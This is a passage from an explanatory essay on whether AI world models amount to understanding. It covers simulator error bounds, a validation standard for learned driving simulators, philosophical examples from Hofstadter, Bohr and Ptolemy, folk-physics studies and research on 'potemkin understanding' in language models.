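Here V(s) is a policy's expected total reward from state s in the real environment, and V̂(s) is its expected total reward from s in the simulator. The discount factor is again γ, and each step's reward lies between 0 and R. The one-step error ε is the largest difference, over all states, actions and sets of next states, between the real and simulated probabilities that the next state falls in the set. This form assumes that the simulator's rewards are correct.

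With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01/0.01² = 99. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the lemma rules out almost nothing. With Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 and the same one-step error, the limit is over 1,100, more than three times the largest possible total for that discount factor.

The true worst case for the first set of numbers is about 50, which is still serious. Suppose a robot carries a tray and earns a reward of 1 for every step until it drops it, with a discount factor of 0.99. The real robot has a 1% chance of dropping the tray at each step, but the simulated robot never drops it. The simulated value is 100 and the real value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, so a simulator that is wrong about one step in a hundred doubles the policy's apparent value.

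Results are often better than this in practice. The lemma allows for every error pushing the total in the same direction, but many real errors are harmless. A simulator can get the colour of the tray wrong without changing the result, just as a value-equivalent model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect its task. A policy can also recover from a small mistake when it sees the next image. And if a simulator makes every policy drop things too often, comparing two policies cancels out much of the error, which may be why rankings are more accurate than success rates.

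Short trials help as well. Suppose each second of generated video has a 1% chance of an error that changes the outcome. An 8-second trial, the length the Gemini team used, has a 92% chance of avoiding such errors, but a one-minute trial has only a 55% chance. Ma and colleagues saw this kind of decline when they ran simulators for 40 seconds. General video models often started plausibly, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. An agent largely avoids this problem if it plans a few seconds ahead and then looks at the real world again, which isn't possible in a test that takes place entirely inside the simulator.

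The lemma is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that ε covers every state and action, while developers usually measure the average error on recorded ones. That average can be low even if the error is large on the actions a new policy prefers.

### What a simulator must show first

In July 2026, Oefinger and colleagues proposed a standard for deciding when a learned simulator's results should count as evidence about a policy. They adapted it from methods for approving hand-built simulators. Engineers can check a hand-built simulator part by part, comparing its tyre model with measurements of tyres and its camera model with real cameras, and then measure the remaining difference between simulation and reality. A generative simulator has no separate tyre model to check, and it often produces futures that were never recorded. The standard therefore has five levels, and a simulator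 must pass each one before moving to the next.

| Level | What the simulator must demonstrate | What its verdict then supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Its video is coherent and stable | Nothing about a policy |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | It responds to the policy, though perhaps inaccurately |
| L2 | Its reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and it refuses cases outside them | Claims within those limits |
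| L3 | People can detect failures at and beyond the limits and trace them to the simulator or the policy | Still only claims within the limits |
| L4 | Within the limits, simulated results correlate with real ones | Evidence about real performance |

Oefinger and colleagues applied the first levels to two open research models of driving, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They scored 400 clips from each model. Each clip had a commanded manoeuvre, and they used a separate network to determine which path the simulated car took.

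| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video in visual features (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Clips with the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Clips ending within 3 m of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
| Longest time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista looked slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands much better. Both passed L1 because they produced the right manoeuvre more often than the one clip in eight expected by chance. The limit of 1.8 metres is half the width of an American traffic lane. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 4 seconds to stop from 100 km/h, and neither model stayed within the limit long enough to test one such emergency stop on a motorway.

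Comparing two models can show that realism and control sometimes diverge, but not how often. The comparison was also uneven, because Oefinger and colleagues generated the Epona clips themselves but took the Vista clips from an earlier benchmark. The last row compares each path with the command, not with how a real car would have moved, so it covers only part of L2. Oefinger and colleagues didn't test whether either model could recognise and refuse unfamiliar cases, and they tested nothing at L3 or L4.

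Hand-built and generative simulators differ less sharply than Oefinger and colleagues suggest. They call a generative simulator's difference from reality "immeasurable", but the Gemini team measured some of it by pairing simulated trials with real ones, and L4 requires the same kind of measurement. Engineers could inspect every part of the hand-built simulator in WorldEval, yet it agreed with reality much less well than the learned one. A hand-built simulator does help engineers reason about untested cases. For example, if they know that its tyre model ignores ice, they can tell without a test that its results for icy roads are unreliable.

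L4 requires only a correlation, and the example with success rates of 90%, 60% and 30% shows that a simulator can have a perfect correlation while getting every rate wrong. To be used for approving cars, the standard would also need to limit the error in absolute rates and require separate evidence about rare accidents. Oefinger and colleagues present the standard as an initial proposal and say they have not yet tested whether its levels are sufficient or in the right order.

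### Behavioural tests or an internal model

None of the five levels requires an internal world model. A developer could pass them all by testing the simulator's outputs, even if the network were a huge collection of heuristics. The standard is a strict version of the usefulness view, and as in Friedman's account, a statement of where a model works is part of the claim. It goes beyond ordinary benchmarks mainly by requiring tests of many actions, limits on where the results apply, and a refusal outside those limits.

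Evidence from the simulator's internal activations could help a developer meet some of these requirements. At L2, unusual activations might reveal an unfamiliar case, as the collapsing videos in WorldEval seem to. At L3, a probe might show whether the simulator had stopped representing a pedestrian before the policy hit them. But Oefinger and colleagues also suggest methods that use only outputs, such as running several simulators and giving no verdict when they disagree.

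The two views differ on cases outside the stated limits. Suppose researchers showed, by reading and editing activations, that a driving simulator calculates stopping distance from speed and grip. Someone who holds the internal-model view could then reasonably give some weight to the simulator's predictions for icy roads, even if it had been tested only on dry ones. Under the standard, those predictions would be given no weight until someone tested the simulator on ice. Researchers have not yet shown that any large video generator calculates motion this way, so the stricter standard is safer for approving a car.

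## Whether an internal world model amounts to understanding

Even if a network had a complete internal world model, some philosophers would deny that it understands its domain. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, defend this objection with three examples from earlier writers. They argue that tracking objects, states and rules of change isn't enough for the kind of understanding people have, but they don't claim that AI systems can't understand things.

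### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer built from dominoes that spring back up after falling. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone sets up 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. Chains of falling dominoes then test possible divisors. If one divides 641 exactly, dominoes fall along a "divisor" branch. Otherwise, they fall along a "prime" branch.

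The dominoes in the divisor branch stay up because 641 is prime. A system that tracks every domino can predict this, and can explain that a particular domino stayed up because its neighbours did. That explanation is true, but it raises the same question about the neighbours. A better explanation is that 641 is prime, and Gupta and Pruthi argue that no amount of domino tracking would reveal this.

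Defenders could reply by giving the model a further state, "this number is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a state can represent anything, defenders can repair every failure by adding another state, and their theory can never be wrong. The added states would also provide the whole explanation, so the idea of a world model would contribute little.

This is a fair complaint about the general theory that understanding consists of having a world model, but it is weaker against a claim about a particular network. A researcher could probe the network's activations for primality, edit them, and see whether the network predicts falling dominoes in the other branch. The network could easily fail this test. She should also check whether the same activations affect the network's answers to questions that don't involve the domino computer, such as whether someone can arrange 641 chairs in a rectangle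 with several rows. If they do, the network represents the general fact that explains the dominoes, and the richer model is a good answer to Hofstadter's example.

Another example is the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know whether each step of a proof is correct and also why the steps come in one order and not another. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's 1990 proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares.

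For the prime 13, Zagier's proof uses the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) with x² + 4yz = 13, which are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). For any prime that is one more than a multiple of 4, Zagier gives a rule that pairs up the triples and leaves exactly one without a partner, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs up triples, and because their number is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged. In that triple y equals z, so the prime is x² + (2y)². Here the triple is (3, 1, 1), and 13 = 3² + 2². Many mathematicians can easily check Zagier's pairing rule but struggle to understand the proof.

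Gupta and Pruthi use the philosopher Jeremy Avigad's list of abilities that show understanding of a proof, such as picking out the key step, explaining why a step is natural and summarising the strategy. They think a model that tracks logical steps has none of these abilities. But some of these abilities depend on answering what-if questions, which a richer model could do. For example, to prove that no finite list of primes is complete, Euclid multiplied the listed primes together and added 1. With 2, 3 and 5 this gives 31, which none of them divides. Subtracting 1 would also work, since it gives 29, but adding 2 would give 32, whose only prime factor is already on the list. A system that can work this out has some grasp of why Euclid added 1. It is harder to say what would make a step natural, since that depends partly on what mathematicians already know.

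The last example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and the atom emits light when an electron drops to a lower one. In hydrogen, orbit n has an energy of −13.6/n² electronvolts. A drop from orbit 3 to orbit 2 releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or 1.89 electronvolts, which matches a red line in hydrogen's light. A system could predict this line by tracking the electron. Gupta and Pruthi follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that nobody understands the theory without knowing what problem Bohr was trying to solve. The problem was that atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies, but the physics of the time implied a continuous range.

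Popper makes a good point about theories, but theories are a different domain from atoms. A person can model hydrogen well without knowing any history, or know the history and get the energies wrong. The example is a reason to specify what a system is supposed to understand, but it doesn't show that a model of the atom leaves out anything about atoms.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses a richer notion of a world model. It says that a model of the physical world should primarily serve understanding, by representing entities, relations and mechanisms, and that prediction should help to test and refine it. This definition would cover what-if questions about Euclid's proof. But it can't explain what understanding is, because it relies on the idea of understanding to say what a good world model does.

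### What philosophers of science ask for

The philosopher Henk de Regt puts more weight on what people can do with a theory. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is consistent, fits the evidence and is intelligible to them. One sign of this intelligibility is that they can see roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. For instance, they can see that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. A student who can only put numbers into the gas equation gets the right pressure without this understanding.

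On this account, intelligibility depends on the user's skills as well as on the theory. Some of Newton's contemporaries found the idea of gravity acting across empty space unintelligible, but later physicists used it with ease. De Regt was writing about scientists, but researchers could similarly test whether a network can work out the rough effect of a change without simulating every step, just as someone who knows that 641 is prime can ignore the individual dominoes.

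Emily Sullivan, also a philosopher, argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people can come to understand something by using a model whose workings they can't follow. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. For example, in Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is completely transparent, counters on a board move when too few of their neighbours share their colour, and even mild preferences produce separate neighbourhoods. But without evidence that real families move for this reason, the model shows only how segregation could happen.

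A network that detects skin cancer from photographs is opaque, but Sullivan thinks doctors can learn from it because they have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. She is more doubtful about a network that apparently predicted sexual orientation from photographs of faces, because there was little independent evidence that facial appearance and sexual orientation are related.

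The skin-cancer case is less secure than Sullivan suggests. The classifier that treated rulers as a sign of cancer had the same medical evidence behind it, but that evidence supports a classifier only if the classifier responds to the mole. Checking whether it does may require testing it on altered photographs or examining its activations. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make a related objection in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022). They accept that people can gain a weak kind of understanding from an opaque network, but deny that people can use such a network to explain a phenomenon fully.

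Sullivan's argument is about what people learn, so it doesn't settle whether the network understands anything. Hakim and Masanam could study how storms develop by disturbing Pangu-Weather, whether or not Pangu-Weather understands storms. People can also overestimate how much a model has helped them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users read explanations of an AI system and felt they understood it, but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

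### Ptolemy's planets

De Regt doesn't require a theory to be true, and Ptolemy's astronomy shows how successful a false one can be. In his second-century model, a stationary Earth sat near the centre of the universe, and each planet moved around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger circle, the deferent. Astronomers used this system for about 1,400 years to predict where planets would appear, usually to within a few degrees and often much more accurately.

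Ptolemy's model of Mars worked because its two circles correspond to the orbits of Mars and the Earth around the Sun. Let M be the position of Mars relative to the Sun, and E the position of the Earth. Seen from the Earth, Mars is at M − E. If both orbits are roughly circular, M goes around a large circle once in a Martian year, and −E goes around a smaller one once in an Earth year. The large circle corresponds to the deferent and the smaller one to the epicycle. The radius of the Earth's orbit is about 0.66 times that of Mars's orbit. Ptolemy gave Mars an epicycle with a radius of 39.5 units and a deferent with a radius of 60, which is also a ratio of about 0.66.

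A researcher could therefore read the ratio of two orbits around the Sun from Ptolemy's system. If she changed the ratio, the predicted positions of Mars would change as they would if the Earth's orbit were larger or smaller. By these standards the system contains a good model, even though no planet moves on an epicycle around an empty point. Gupta and Pruthi also mention Ptolemaic astronomy, as a reminder that people's mental models are models of their theories, which may be out of date.

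The system did worse on observations other than position. To get the Moon's position right, Ptolemy brought it almost twice as close to the Earth at some half-moons as at some full moons. The Moon should then have looked almost twice as wide at those half-moons, and anyone could see that it didn't. He also kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never look full. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases. This did not prove that the Earth moves, because Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, which predicts the same phases.

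Researchers who find a coherent model inside a network should therefore be careful about what they infer from it, because the model may match the domain only in the respects that the training data could reveal. For example, people can use Ptolemy's system to find Mars in the night sky, but not to send a spacecraft there.

### People's models of balls and zips

If understanding required a complete and accurate model, people would understand very little. In *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces* (1980), Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked 47 university students to draw the path of a ball after it left a curved tube lying flat. The ball goes straight, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. About half the students drew a curved path when the tube was a spiral, and about 30% drew one for a ball whirling on a string that breaks. Some of the students who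 made these mistakes had taken physics courses.

McCloskey later argued that many people hold a theory like the medieval idea of impetus, in which a moving object carries an internal force that gradually runs out. But people may not apply one theory consistently. In 1986 Mary Kaiser, John Jonides and Joanne Alexander found that people predicted the path of water from a curved hose more accurately than the path of a ball from a curved tube. The physics is the same in both cases, so their knowledge seems to have depended partly on how familiar the situation was.

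In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) studied how well people think they understand everyday devices. Participants rated their understanding of things such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks on a seven-point scale, wrote step-by-step explanations of some of them, and then rated themselves again. In the first study, with 16 graduate students, the average rating fell from about 4 to about 3. People were much less overconfident about film plots and procedures such as baking.

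*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison in defence of AI systems, arguing that it seems odd to demand that they solve problems most people couldn't reason through without mistakes. This is a good reply to anyone who would conclude from a single error that a system doesn't understand something. However, Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding when they found they couldn't explain a device, whereas the co-folding models remained confident when the binding pocket was full, which makes their ignorance more dangerous.

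### Right definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that people's mistakes also have a structure that makes them easier to detect. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the common mistakes can rule them out with a few questions.

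Mancoridis and colleagues represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in Fₕ that agrees with f* on S must be f*. Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways, by expecting 5-8-5 or by accepting any poem with three lines. An examiner can catch both mistakes by asking about one 5-7-5 poem and one 4-4-4 poem, so these two questions are a keystone. But a language model might answer both correctly and also accept every poem about computers as a haiku. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name.

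They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using each concept's definition as its keystone. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to classify examples, write one that met certain conditions, or edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly answered that the words don't rhyme.

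| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Writing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

The potemkin rate is the share of questions a model answers incorrectly after defining the concept correctly. The classification rate doubles this share so that random guessing scores 1. Mancoridis and colleagues give an overall classification rate of 0.44 in one version of their paper, but the rates for the seven models average 0.55 in both versions.

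They also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing, the average inconsistency was 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini, a reasoning model, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded their own answers. The potemkin rate was 0.62, which means the grade was not the expected one about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may grade its own mistakes as correct. But an arithmetic slip or an ambiguous question can also cause a disagreement without any misunderstanding of the concept, so the true rate could be lower.

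A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes two important criticisms: students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people make them. McCloskey's results give reason to doubt their view, although his students didn't first have to state the law of motion they broke. The post also says that doubling makes the rates look worse. It then halves all of them, although the paper doubled only the classification rates, so the post's figures of 20% for writing and editing are too low.

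Some of the labels are also debatable. For the psychology concepts, three psychologists voted on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and a model that disagreed with the majority may still have understood the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether a definition alone was too easy a keystone. Models that also classified some examples correctly were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. That standard is demanding, since a model that is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten independent questions right.

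Much stronger models have replaced all seven that were tested, and nobody appears to have published the same test on later models. Other tests have found similar gaps in newer systems. According to *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), models including Claude Sonnet 4 could explain how to compare decimals such as 9.9 and 9.11 but didn't reliably compare them correctly. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), researchers changed one condition in each problem so that the standard method no longer applied. Reasoning narrowed the performance gap between the original and altered problems for every model but didn't close it. Several models gave the exact wrong numbers the researchers had predicted the standard method would produce.

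*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a harder test, in which three models had to infer and apply an invented law of decay. None of the 15 trials passed every stage. In 23 of 60 answers, the predicted change had the right direction but the wrong size, typically because the model stated the new law correctly and then calculated with ordinary physics. For example, if the law makes a ball's speed fall by 10% each second, a model that applies the 10% to the ball's energy instead will predict that the speed falls by only about 5%, because energy depends on the square of the speed. Five trials per model are too few to establish how common such failures are, but the results show that current models can sometimes describe a rule without following it.

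### Degrees, domains and trust

One response to these gaps is to say that a system understands only if its correct actions result from correct explanations. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), which takes this view, compares models with a student who gives the right answer while ignoring the teacher's sound explanation. Researchers could test for this kind of understanding by changing a model's explanation and checking whether its action changes to match. Many people would fail this standard when riding a bicycle, since they can't explain how it stays up.

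Others prefer a narrower term. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Yildirim and Paul's proposal that language models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions. Critics reply that even this term is dangerous, because it leads people to misjudge the technology's limits. Their worry is reasonable. When a teacher says that a pupil understands fractions, people expect the pupil to manage fractions she hasn't seen before. Despite their flaws, the potemkin results are good evidence that people can't safely expect the same of a language model that gives a correct definition.

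Refusing to use the word "understanding" would hide real differences between systems. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains but lack the experience, lasting internal state and continual learning that human understanding involves. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), research on activations provides evidence of several kinds of understanding. A network may connect different appearances of the same thing, connect facts about it, or find a principle behind those facts. It may also rely on other mechanisms, so finding one of these connections doesn't show that the network uses such connections everywhere.

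Test results also suggest that understanding comes in degrees. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) uses puzzles in which a model must work out a rule and apply it to ten new cases. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one case in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Its average accuracy was between 61% and 66%. If each answer had an independent 64% chance of being right, the model would have solved all ten cases in about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have grasped some rules much better than others, which a single verdict on whether it understands the puzzles would hide.

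People can often decide whether to trust a system without agreeing on whether it "understands". Suppose a teacher wants a language model to mark haikus. She can test it on 200 poems that she has already marked, including some with unusual mistakes. If it marks the ordinary poems correctly but not the unusual ones, she can use it for the ordinary ones and mark the rest herself. If she can't tell in advance which poems are unusual, she needs evidence that the model counts syllables in any poem, and she can look for that without deciding whether the model understands haikus.
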